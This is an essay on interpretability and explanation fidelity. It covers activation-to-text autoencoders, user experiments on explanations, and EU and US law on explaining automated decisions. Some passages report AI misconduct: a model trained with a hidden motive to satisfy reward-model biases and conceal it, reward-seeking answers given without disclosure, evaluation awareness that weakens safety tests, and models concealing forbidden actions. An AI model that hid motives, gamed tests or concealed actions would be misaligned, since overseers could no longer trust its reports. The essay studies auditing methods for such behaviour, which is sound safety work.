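Independent researchers tested how much the descriptions depend on Claude's initial guesses. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open language model, and trained two autoencoders, one in the usual way and one with guesses that Claude had been told to make false in every case. Claude then judged how many of each autoencoder's claims were true of the text.

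| | Ordinary guesses | False guesses |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two systems ended with almost the same FVE, although one made about eleven times as many true claims as the other. A rule that accepted descriptions from any system with an FVE above 0.65 would have accepted them from both. In the ordinary system, the share of true claims fell by almost two-thirds while the FVE rose.

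A few true words may be enough for a good reconstruction. Even when Claude invented everything else, it almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly. A system trained only on the final passage of each ordinary guess, which concerns that last word, reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also have varied with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor could learn to use.

In another, more encouraging experiment, the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every guess, and the verbalizer learned to repeat it. The sentence disappeared within the first 100 of about 780 steps of training on the rebuilding error. It was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. Training seems to remove text that carries no information about the activation, but it can keep informative text even when that text is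 false.

These were small systems trained on 20,000 documents, and even the ordinary one made far fewer true claims than Anthropic's system for Opus 4.6, so the result may not hold for larger models. It does show that FVE can be good even when nearly every claim is false.

### Changing a rhyme by editing its description

The rebuilding error is not the only test available. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also edited descriptions and used them in intervention tests.

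They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of the activation at the end of that line suggested that the model already planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other. This gave a difference Δ, which they added to the model's real activation h:

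new activation = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the activation vector, and α sets the strength of the change. The model had previously completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". After the change, one completion ended with "a ferocious mouse".

The edit worked about half the time. At high enough strengths "rabbit" disappeared, but some of the new lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation entirely with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

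Adding an activation built from text about mice might make the word "mouse" more likely, whether or not the model had a plan. A second experiment partly avoids this problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the description, without mentioning odd numbers, so that even numbers were penalized instead of rewarded. The model gave odd numbers more often after this edit than after a random change of activation. However, the behaviour depends on small details of the prompt and seems not to appear when people use the model through its public interface.

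### Identifying a state without saying what it does

Šekrst and Geld divide descriptions into two parts. The first identifies an activation, for example as one that occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately". The second characterizes what the activation does, in this example with the claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news.

The reconstructor may need only the words "sorry" and "unfortunately" to produce the right activation. If so, deleting the part about softening bad news would not change the score. Replacing that part with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would affect the score only by changing the rebuilt activation. If the false claim moved that activation closer to the original, the score would rise.

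Šekrst and Geld think the claim-removal test supports them because related false claims helped the reconstructor more than unrelated ones, as they would expect if the score measured closeness instead of truth. But a score that gave partial credit for truth would rank the claims in the same order, since a claim that names the wrong Korean chronicle still correctly conveys that the text is about Korean history. Their other point about the test is stronger. Every claim that the researchers deleted was about the text, so the test provides no evidence about claims that describe the model's processing.

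They accept that the edited descriptions changed the model's behaviour, and conclude that the words identified a state that influences the output. But they don't think this shows that the state is a belief about rewards. It might represent the instructions in the prompt, or a tendency towards a certain kind of answer, and the same edit could affect any of these. The distinction matters more to someone who wants to know whether a model was being deceptive than to an engineer who only wants to know whether changing the state will change the answer.

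The disagreement is sharpest over evaluation awareness, a model's internal representation that it is being tested. This can undermine safety tests, because a model may behave better when it recognises one. Anthropic reports signs of it in the descriptions for 26% of problems in a well-known programming test and under 1% of ordinary conversations with users. The signs became more common when researchers pushed the model's activations towards test awareness, and tended to become rarer when they made the test prompts more realistic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the method detects awareness that the model doesn't mention. They add that the percentages are useful only for comparison, because a rate of 20% does not mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

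Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing "this prompt looks artificial" would have responded the same way to all these changes. Nobody can observe the belief directly, so the usual advice to confirm a description by other means is hardest to follow in the cases that matter most for safety.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede much of this. They warn that the verbalizer is an opaque language model and could infer things that the activation doesn't contain, and that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given phrase. Some information may also be impossible for a model to put into words. They recommend using the descriptions to generate hypotheses, and they support each of their case studies with another method.

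The best reply to Šekrst and Geld is therefore that a test of the whole system need not certify every sentence if researchers can test the important ones separately. Šekrst and Geld themselves suggest how to do this with the editing procedure. A researcher changes only the part of the description that characterizes the activation and runs both versions through the reconstructor. If the output doesn't change, the score doesn't support that part. If it does change, the researcher can apply the difference to the model and check whether the model behaves as the claim predicts. This would take much less work than tracing a circuit by hand and would show readers which claims had passed a test.

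"The model believes this is a test" and "the model represents this prompt as artificial" are different claims only if they lead to different predictions, and someone has to work out what those predictions are. Until then, the accurate plain-language report is the vaguer claim that the model distinguishes these prompts from ordinary use.

Public reports have been less careful. Anthropic titled its announcement "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", and some news coverage repeated the idea that the method reveals what models really think. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator could treat a description as a confession, or the lack of an incriminating description as proof of innocence. Anthropic does warn in the announcement that descriptions can be wrong and include invented details, but a layperson wouldn't learn from this warning that the FVE doesn't check the claims about thoughts.

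### What unreliable descriptions helped to find

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. Researchers examined five such conversations, each involving a different language. The descriptions mentioned the language of the answer long before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. In one conversation, references to Russian appeared before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

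This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. The descriptions were useful because they directed the search. Once the researchers had found the faulty data, it no longer mattered how many other details in the descriptions were false.

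In a second case, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that instead of the tool. The researchers then traced which internal components had influenced the answer and found that both numbers had, though the model's own had more influence. The descriptions were broadly right but omitted the influence of the tool's number.

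Anthropic chose these cases for publication, so they don't show how often a description sends researchers in the wrong direction. An auditing experiment gives a better idea of the success rate. The researchers used a version of Haiku 3.5 that an earlier team had trained to have a hidden motive. It had learned from invented documents that reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, have dozens of odd preferences, such as for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught it to satisfy many of these preferences and conceal why. An AI agent then questioned the model and tried to discover the motive.

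Agents that could use the descriptions succeeded 12 to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without them succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for examining the model's internals. A typical successful agent first got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found descriptions that connected this with known biases of reward models.

That is a large relative improvement, but at least 85% of attempts still failed. The descriptions helped agents find the common cause of the odd behaviours without significantly increasing the number of behaviours they found. The choice of layer also mattered, as autoencoders trained on a later layer often produced descriptions that included individual preferences but not the reward models behind them. The descriptions raised the success rate when agents could search the data from every stage of training, but added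 nothing when agents could search only the data from the first stage, which contained the invented documents and where searching alone worked well.

The success rate is more relevant than the FVE to someone auditing a model, because it measures whether the descriptions help with the audit. The researchers could calculate it only because they already knew the hidden motive. Auditors of an ordinary model would not know whether it had a hidden motive, let alone what the motive was.

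Describing every word in a text also becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 words, because the verbalizer writes about 500 words or word fragments for each activation. An auditor of a longer text has to choose which words to examine and may miss the important ones.

### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Researchers disagree about whether they should settle for partial descriptions of this kind. The ambitious approach is to analyze a network until they fully understand its mechanisms. The pragmatic approach is to choose an important safety problem, use whatever method helps, and judge the method by its results on that problem.

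Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from the ambitious approach to the pragmatic one during 2025. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the new approach has already proved more promising. Their main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers altered the model's activations to counteract its awareness of being tested. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda recommends tasks that can be done on today's models, stand in for important safety problems and give testable results.

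Anthropic's team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so people who read only its written reasoning may miss more. Another reason is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions, and investigators need to explain publicly why the models did so.

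According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving practical. Anthropic already bases some of the monitors for its working models on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

This change in what researchers are working on doesn't show that complete explanations are impossible. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues that the outlook for understanding mechanisms is much better than many researchers believe. Many had concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, partly because almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image model, were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames this difficulty on ordinary design problems and weak tools. With later improvements to the design, but the same size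 and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

If Cammarata is right, short sentences about neurons could be more accurate than the early results on GPT-2 suggested. But Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and even a correct sentence for every neuron would not explain how the neurons work together. The elimination account of the small S₅ networks was right about typical neurons but could not guarantee that any network would give even one correct answer.

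The better approach depends partly on what someone needs to establish. The engineers who wanted to know why Opus 4.6 answered in Russian could stop once they found the faulty training data. Showing that a model has no hidden motive takes more than a few useful discoveries, because a description at a word or layer nobody has examined might reveal one. A complete account of the mechanism could in principle settle the matter, but nobody has one for a large language model.

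## Experiments with the people who read explanations

The auditing experiment measured what AI agents could do with descriptions of a model's activations. Other researchers have given explanations to people, mostly laypeople, and measured what those people gained from them. These experiments are the most direct test of the accessibility view.

An explanation may make a reader feel better informed, help her predict the model's outputs on new cases (which researchers call simulatability), or help her make better decisions, for instance by noticing when the model is wrong. Experiments often find one of these benefits without the others.

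### How people rate their own understanding

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a 2002 experiment by the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil. Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood the workings of 48 things, including everyday objects such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, they gave lower scores. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

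*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that one cause is that people may confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing its mechanism. Someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to connect a phone to it, not to hear about radio waves. Likewise, a loan applicant who learns which debt to pay off may feel she knows how the bank's model works, when she only knows how to get one result from it.

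Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the same illusion in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* Their participants, 40 in supervised sessions and 107 online, acted as private lenders and saw 16 loan requests, each with a model's estimate of the risk of default. Shading showed how much each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the estimate, as calculated by SHAP. Participants rated their own understanding lower after the researchers tested them on how the model behaved.

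The shading was precise about each borrower, since SHAP's contributions add up exactly to the difference between that borrower's estimate and the average estimate. But the model was 100 decision trees that voted, so the effect of one fact could depend on the others. A bad credit record might count heavily against one borrower and hardly at all against another. A lender who generalises from the first borrower to the second may wrongly feel that she understands the model.

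Ratings can also be too low. *Better Together?* (2024) reports that most of the novices who studied explanations of an AI system rated their understanding the same as before, although they said in conversation that it had improved. The explanations had made them aware of how much there was to know, so they judged themselves by a stricter standard. The paper also cites an experiment in which people given no explanation rated their understanding higher than people given faithful explanations did.

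### Ratings of text written by language models

Recent experiments with language models still rely on such ratings. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 online participants seven charts and heat maps about subjects such as credit risk, heart attacks and faulty circuit boards. Each participant saw all seven twice, first or second with an explanation written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the other time without one. With the explanation, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. People who rarely used such charts gained the most.

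Truss and colleagues did not test whether anyone understood the models better. They acknowledge that the text may have given people real understanding or only the illusion of it, and either would explain the ratings. Some of the text also gave people a reason for trust unrelated to how the model worked. The explanation of the circuit-board heat map said that such maps had raised factory inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Perceived understanding rose more for this heat map than for any of the other six displays.

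*Selecting the Right LLM for eGov Explanations* (2025) compares explanations of tax refunds written by four language models. It measures what it calls fidelity by asking readers to rate how complete and sound the explanations are and how well they convey causes. A taxpayer who has never seen the system cannot know whether an explanation covers everything relevant to her application, so her rating measures how plausible the explanation seems.

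The user evidence for Explanatory AI is also about what people want. Meske and colleagues interviewed and observed six nursing staff in German home care, and interviewed six AI experts. They used the results to write design principles and draw mock-ups of an interface. They don't describe testing comprehension or comparing the interface with a standard tool. Interviews can show which questions nurses need answered, but researchers would have to test a working system to learn whether its answers help.

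### Apartment prices from a model in plain view

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 laypeople that measured both prediction and decisions. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that multiplied facts about each apartment by fixed amounts and added up the results. Some participants saw these amounts, and others saw only the predicted price. Within each group, half had a model that used two facts (floor area and number of bathrooms) and half had one that used eight. The two models gave the same rounded prediction for almost every apartment, so differences between the groups came mainly from how the researchers presented the model.

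The visible amounts are the model itself, so they explain it with perfect fidelity. Going from two facts to eight therefore changes how easy the explanation is to use but not how faithful it is.

After practising on ten apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for each new one, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. Errors in guessing the model's predictions were smallest among people who could see the two-fact model and largest among people who could see the eight-fact model. The eight-fact group had a complete and exact account of the model, but predicted it less accurately than people who had practised without seeing any workings.

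Better prediction did not lead to better decisions. People who could see the two-fact model followed its advice no more closely than people with the hidden eight-fact model, although copying it would have improved their estimates for ordinary apartments. In the first experiment they said they had more confidence in the model, but their price estimates didn't reflect this.

The researchers also tested whether people noticed a serious mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it predicted a very high price for an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see the model's workings stayed closer to this prediction than those who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who had no model made smaller errors than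 people who had one. Among those with a model, the ones who could see its workings made larger errors.

Showing people the workings did not always have this effect. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they met the model, and those who then saw its workings corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. In the fourth, a note that the apartment was unusual almost removed the difference between participants who saw the workings and those who did not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the workings had overloaded people, who then overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms.

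### Explanations that help people check an answer

Explanations did improve decisions in other tasks. In a factory study by Senoner and colleagues, for example, inspectors found 93% of the defects with heat maps and 82% without them, and they worked just as fast.

In the maze experiments in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), an AI system chose an exit, and participants saw its path either drawn on the maze or written beside it as directions such as "left, left, up". The two formats contain the same information, but the written one takes more effort to follow.

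In both tasks, people can check the system's answer without understanding how the system works. An inspector can look at the highlighted spot for a missing component, and someone solving a maze can see whether the path runs into a wall. People can't check the apartment model's price this way, because they can multiply and add the amounts correctly and still not know whether the price is reasonable. An explanation can therefore improve people's decisions without making the model more predictable to them, and the reverse is also possible.

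This partly supports the accessibility view, since what mattered was whether people could use the explanation for the task. But good decisions do not show that an explanation is faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of random highlights illustrates.

### Heat maps and predicting an image classifier

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), Colin, Fel and colleagues tested prediction directly by having 1,150 online participants learn to predict the decisions of image classifiers. In each of three training rounds, participants saw five pictures with the classifier's decisions, and most also saw a heat map for every picture. They then predicted the decisions on seven new pictures without heat maps, so they could not read the answer off a map.

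For comparison, some participants trained without heat maps. Others saw control maps, which marked the eye-catching parts of a picture without using the classifier. The usefulness of a method was

usefulness = (share of decisions predicted correctly after training with its maps) / (share predicted correctly after training without maps)

Each of the three tasks used a different classifier. The first told huskies from wolves by whether the background was grass or snow. The second separated two families of leaves that laypeople can't easily tell apart. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In the husky and fox tasks, half of each classifier's decisions were wrong, so participants could not succeed just by naming the animal.

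| Heat maps | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Control maps | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The best maps helped a lot with huskies and wolves, where participants predicted about 82% of decisions correctly instead of 62%. They helped less with the leaves and not at all with the foxes. On the first two tasks, people learned more from maps based on the classifier than from control maps, so the benefit came at least partly from what the maps showed about the classifier. Colin and colleagues also conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the control maps' scores only weakly support this because two are only slightly below 1 and the third is slightly above.

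Colin and colleagues then compared each method's usefulness with its score on Deletion, a common fidelity measure based on removing the most highlighted pixels. Methods with better scores were not more useful to people. On the husky and leaf tasks, the least useful methods had some of the best scores.

This is the clearest evidence that a fidelity score can fail to predict whether an explanation helps anyone. But the comparison covered only six methods on each task. Faithfulness may have been irrelevant, or the score may have failed to measure it, because scores based on removing pixels have the problems that Dembinsky and colleagues raised. The control maps at least partly support the second possibility, because they have no connection with the classifier and were less useful on the two tasks where any maps helped.

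The fox images show a limit of heat maps that a better score would not remove. As in Rudin's example of the husky and the flute, a heat map marks which part of an image the classifier uses but not what it detects there. Colin and colleagues found that maps became less useful as the highlighted parts of the two classes looked more alike. A sentence such as "it chooses kit fox when the ears are large" could supply the missing information, but researchers would have to check that it was true.

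### How a 98% faithful summary misled law students

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) set out to mislead people. They built a model that predicted whether defendants released on bail would flee or commit another crime. The model used race and gender, which 47 law students had said such a model must not use, and ignored previous jail terms and missed court dates, which the students most wanted it to use.

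Lakkaraju and Bastani then wrote three summaries of the model as if-then rules. Of the 47 students, 41 took part in the main test. Each saw either one summary or the model itself, which was also a list of rules, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail terms and missed court dates | Agreement with the model | Students who would deploy it |
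|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| First summary | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second summary | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third summary | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each percentage comes from only about ten students, but the differences are very large. They also match the reasons students gave, which mostly concerned whether race and gender appeared in the rules. A warning that the summaries described correlations, not causes, did not prevent the mistake.

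The third summary was easy to read, and a student who applied its rules correctly would have predicted the model's decision in about 98 cases out of 100. She would still have approved a model that she would almost certainly have rejected if she had seen the model itself. Correlations between the inputs made this close agreement possible, as in Rudin's COMPAS example. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even a summary that agrees perfectly with the model can mislead in this way.

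A low score therefore did not cause the harm. The students needed to know what the model relied on, and an intervention test on race would have shown that better than the explanation's agreement with the model's decisions. In a small follow-up, six other participants could ask for summaries that showed how the model treated people of different races and genders, and only one trusted the model.

People can draw false conclusions from an explanation even when nobody intends to mislead them. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) tested what people understood from four kinds of explanation, including charts of how important each input was. When people found an explanation easy, they understood what it stated better but were more often wrong about what it left open. For example, a chart that marks income as the most important input does not show whether a higher income always raises the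 score, but a reader may assume that it does.

Training in machine learning doesn't reliably prevent such mistakes. Chromik and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, in which data scientists and machine-learning engineers used standard tools to visualise how models work. They missed many of the problems in the data and models because they took the pictures at face value. The tools seemed to encourage quick judgments instead of careful analysis.

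### Varying truth and completeness

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) came closest of these studies to varying fidelity by itself. The researchers built a music recommender and gave 17 people without a computing background up to eight songs each, with explanations on paper. They varied soundness, which is how true each part of an explanation is, separately from completeness, which is how much of the system it covers.

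The recommender first found artists through listeners with similar tastes, then chose songs by a vote of 100 decision trees. The soundest explanations showed some of the actual trees. Less sound ones showed a single tree that imitated the vote, or a rule that used only one feature, such as loudness. More complete explanations covered more of the similar listeners, and the most complete also included a diagram of the whole process. Kulesza and colleagues scored participants' understanding as the number of correct statements they made about the recommender minus the number of incorrect ones.

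| Soundness | Completeness | Understanding of the recommender | Trust in the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Three of the four best scores | Mostly high |
| Medium | Medium | Mostly among the lowest scores | In between |
| High | Low | Among the lowest scores | Higher than with low soundness |
| Low | High | Second-best average | The three lowest ratings |

In an experiment by Kulesza and colleagues, people who received the fullest and truest explanations understood the most, and only they correctly described how the recommender chose songs. The researchers had expected the most detailed explanations to overwhelm people and the medium ones to work best. Detail about the trees without an overview seemed to distract people, who kept rereading the song sheets and paid less attention to how the recommender chose artists.

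The second-best average is weaker evidence for untrue explanations than it seems, because that group's explanation was unsound only about how the recommender chose songs. The part about how it chose artists was as true and complete as the best group's, and most of the group's understanding may have come from that part.

Some participants found the one-feature rule suspicious. One complained, "It says loudness again", and could not see why energy never mattered. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that readers cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, but these participants could compare several explanations from the same system. They still could not tell what kind of fault they had found, since they rated the explanations as incomplete as well as untrue.

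Their opinions also did not reliably reflect what they had learned. The group with the one-feature rule thought the explanations were well worth the effort but trusted them least. Across all participants, those who understood the recommender better were slightly less satisfied with its recommendations.

With four or five people in each group, these results are suggestive at best. No group had both low soundness and low completeness, so the design cannot show how the two interact. Neither quality is the same as simplicity, since the sounder explanations were more complicated and the more complete ones were longer.

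### When fidelity helps a reader

Low fidelity can harm understanding, but the amount of harm depends on where the error is. On two of the three tasks, people learned less from the control maps, which had no connection with the classifier, than from real maps. Truss and colleagues cite research in which people who received incorrect explanations alongside correct advice picked up faulty reasoning and kept using it after the AI's help ended. In the bail experiment, the third summary's predictions differed from the model's in fewer than two cases in 100, but it still led most of its readers to the wrong decision, mainly because it gave them a false impression about race.

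High fidelity does not help people who can't use the explanation. The eight-fact apartment model had perfect fidelity and gave the worst results. Accurate detail helped in the music study, where people had up to two hours with a researcher present and a diagram showing how the parts fitted together. The apartment participants worked alone on one price after another. Time and guidance may explain the opposite results, but the tasks differ in so many other ways that this is only a guess.

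Ratings of clarity, trust or helpfulness are useful for judging whether people will read or accept an explanation. They are evidence of understanding only alongside a test that people could fail, such as predicting the model's next decision. The ratings in the study by Truss and colleagues would mean much more if participants had also had to predict what the models would do with new cases.

To separate the effects of fidelity and simplicity, researchers would have to vary both in the same experiment. The apartment task would suit this well. One group could see the true two-fact model and another the true eight-fact model. Two more groups could see the same lists with a false amount for each bathroom, say $150,000 instead of $350,000. All four groups would predict the model's prices for new apartments. If the short false list led to better predictions than the long true one, that inaccuracy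 would have hurt people's predictions less than the extra detail. The apartment experiments couldn't test this because every visible model was exact, and the bail experiment couldn't because its summaries differed by less than two percentage points in fidelity.

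## What laws and standards require of an explanation

A company that refuses someone credit is often legally required to explain why. The main EU and US rules mostly require an explanation that is true of the decision and that the person affected can understand, but none of them sets a minimum fidelity score.

### A refused phone contract

When a company or authority makes a significant decision about someone by purely automated means, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives that person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The information must be concise, intelligible and in plain language. The regulation doesn't specify how accurate it must be, and legal scholars disagreed for years about whether the regulation creates a right to an explanation at all.

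The leading case is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company in Austria relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet when it refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract. Dun & Bradstreet told CK little more than that it had given certain facts about her equal weight. In 2019 an Austrian court found that this was not enough for her to understand her score. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce that decision, refused to do so, although Dun & Bradstreet had told CK nothing more.

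CK challenged the refusal before the Administrative Court in Vienna. The judges noticed that the information she had received seemed to be false, because it gave her a very good credit rating, but the phone company had turned her down for a poor one.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court said that CK needed the mathematical formula, the value given to each fact about her, and the ranges within which different facts received the same value. To let her check these, Dun & Bradstreet would also have to provide the details of at least 25 similar people whom it had scored by the same rule. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required this much, and suggested that the right would be useless if people could not check what companies told them, since any company could then give incorrect information.

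### What the Court said about formulas

The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" means the explanation must be faithful, so a plausible account of how lenders usually judge people would not be enough, even if CK found it helpful. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain any difference between the rating it had reported to her and the one it had used.

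The Court held that a company cannot meet its duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. An exact copy of a model would have perfect fidelity but would fail this test. The Court added that a company must explain its model even if the model is complicated.

The Court found support for both requirements in the word "meaningful", whose equivalents differ in meaning across the EU's languages. The Dutch and Portuguese versions of the GDPR call for useful information and the Romanian version for relevant information, while the German and English words can mean either intelligible or valuable. The Court treated these meanings as complementary.

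It also suggested a practical way to satisfy both requirements. The Vienna court could decide that it was enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company can find this out exactly by changing one fact and running the model again, then report the answer in one sentence without disclosing the formula.

Such a sentence can be true but leave out what matters most. Suppose an applicant scores 480 and needs 500. The company reruns its model and finds that she would have scored 502 with 3,000 euros more income, 510 with one fewer late payment, and 505 with a different postcode. If it tells her only about her income, the explanation is true, but she won't know that she could have passed by living elsewhere, which might be her best reason to contest the decision. The Court also requires that people be able to understand which of their data the company used,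 so she should at least learn that her postcode was included, but a list of the data would not tell her that the postcode alone could have changed the outcome.

*Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the EU that does not bind the Court, states that the explanation must also let people understand how the company used their data. The corresponding paragraph of the judgment mentions only which data the company used. The difference matters to an applicant whose postcode counted against them, although the duty to explain the procedure "actually applied" may already require the company to explain how it used the data.

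### Whether the recipient must be able to check

CK discovered the problem only because the explanation contradicted the decision. If Dun & Bradstreet had reported the poor rating correctly but attributed it to the wrong facts, she would probably have had no reason to doubt the explanation.

Richard de la Tour (2024), the Court's Advocate General, who advises the judges before they rule, wanted to give people a way to detect such errors. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, he proposed that the information be easy to understand and complete enough for the person to verify its accuracy. The person should be able to confirm that there is an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result.

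But Richard de la Tour also concluded that companies need not disclose their algorithms, which laypeople could not understand, and in principle need not disclose other people's data. It is hard to see how CK could verify a causal link without the algorithm or that data. The opinion mentions anonymised examples of similar decisions as an aid to understanding, and these would help somewhat.

With the expert's 25 cases, CK, or someone helping her, could apply the disclosed formula to each person and check whether it gave the right score. This would measure an agreement rate. If the formula were wrong for 10% of people and the cases were a random sample, the chance that all 25 would match would be only 7% (0.9²⁵). If it were wrong for 2%, the chance would be 60%. The test would therefore usually expose a badly wrong formula but would often miss one that was wrong about a small group.

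The Court did not repeat the Advocate General's second condition. It said that people can check whether their personal data are correct, but not that they must be able to check the explanation itself. If a company thinks the information includes trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

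The Vienna court had suggested that the authority or court receiving the secret material could also check whether the explanation was true. The Court of Justice of the EU did not expressly give them that task. But the GDPR already lets data protection authorities obtain any information they need for their work, so an authority could compare the explanation with the model.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

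Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a second right. They can ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the organisation bases the decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The high-risk list includes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, as the trade association Leaseurope notes.

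This right is broader than the GDPR's in that it does not require the decision to be purely automated. If a bank employee makes the final decision after reading a model's score, the applicant may still have a right to an explanation. But according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 86*, the right applies only where other EU law does not provide it.

Article 86 of the AI Act requires explanations to be clear and meaningful but does not mention accuracy. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the GDPR's definition of the right to explanation also applies to the AI Act. If courts agree, an explanation under Article 86 will also have to describe the procedure actually used to make the decision. Even if they disagree, it would be odd to call a false explanation meaningful.

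This right will probably have no practical effect before December 2027. Article 86 falls under the AI Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, which the amendment of July 2026 did not change. However, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. For the kinds of systems that Article 86 covers, those rules now start on 2 December 2027. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, explained in a working paper on the proposed amendment that no system counts as high-risk until the definition applies, even though Article 86 "may already apply".

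For most high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date, the amended AI Act applies only if their design later changes significantly. A bank that keeps its current credit model may therefore owe applicants no explanation under Article 86 even in 2028, though the GDPR would still apply if the decision was purely automated.

### Specific reasons under Regulation B

US lenders had to explain credit refusals long before neural networks became common. Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under this regulation, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It is not enough to say that she fell short of the required score or the lender's internal standards.

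The regulation's official interpretations require the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. A lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. It must disclose the real reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The rule puts faithfulness before plausibility. A rule of this kind would also have ruled out the misleading bail summary that omitted race and gender.

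The requirements for clarity are weaker. Lenders must present written reasons clearly and conspicuously, and the official interpretations advise that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. A lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of the more informative "too short a period of residence". An applicant given the shorter reason may not know what to change, even though the reason is true.

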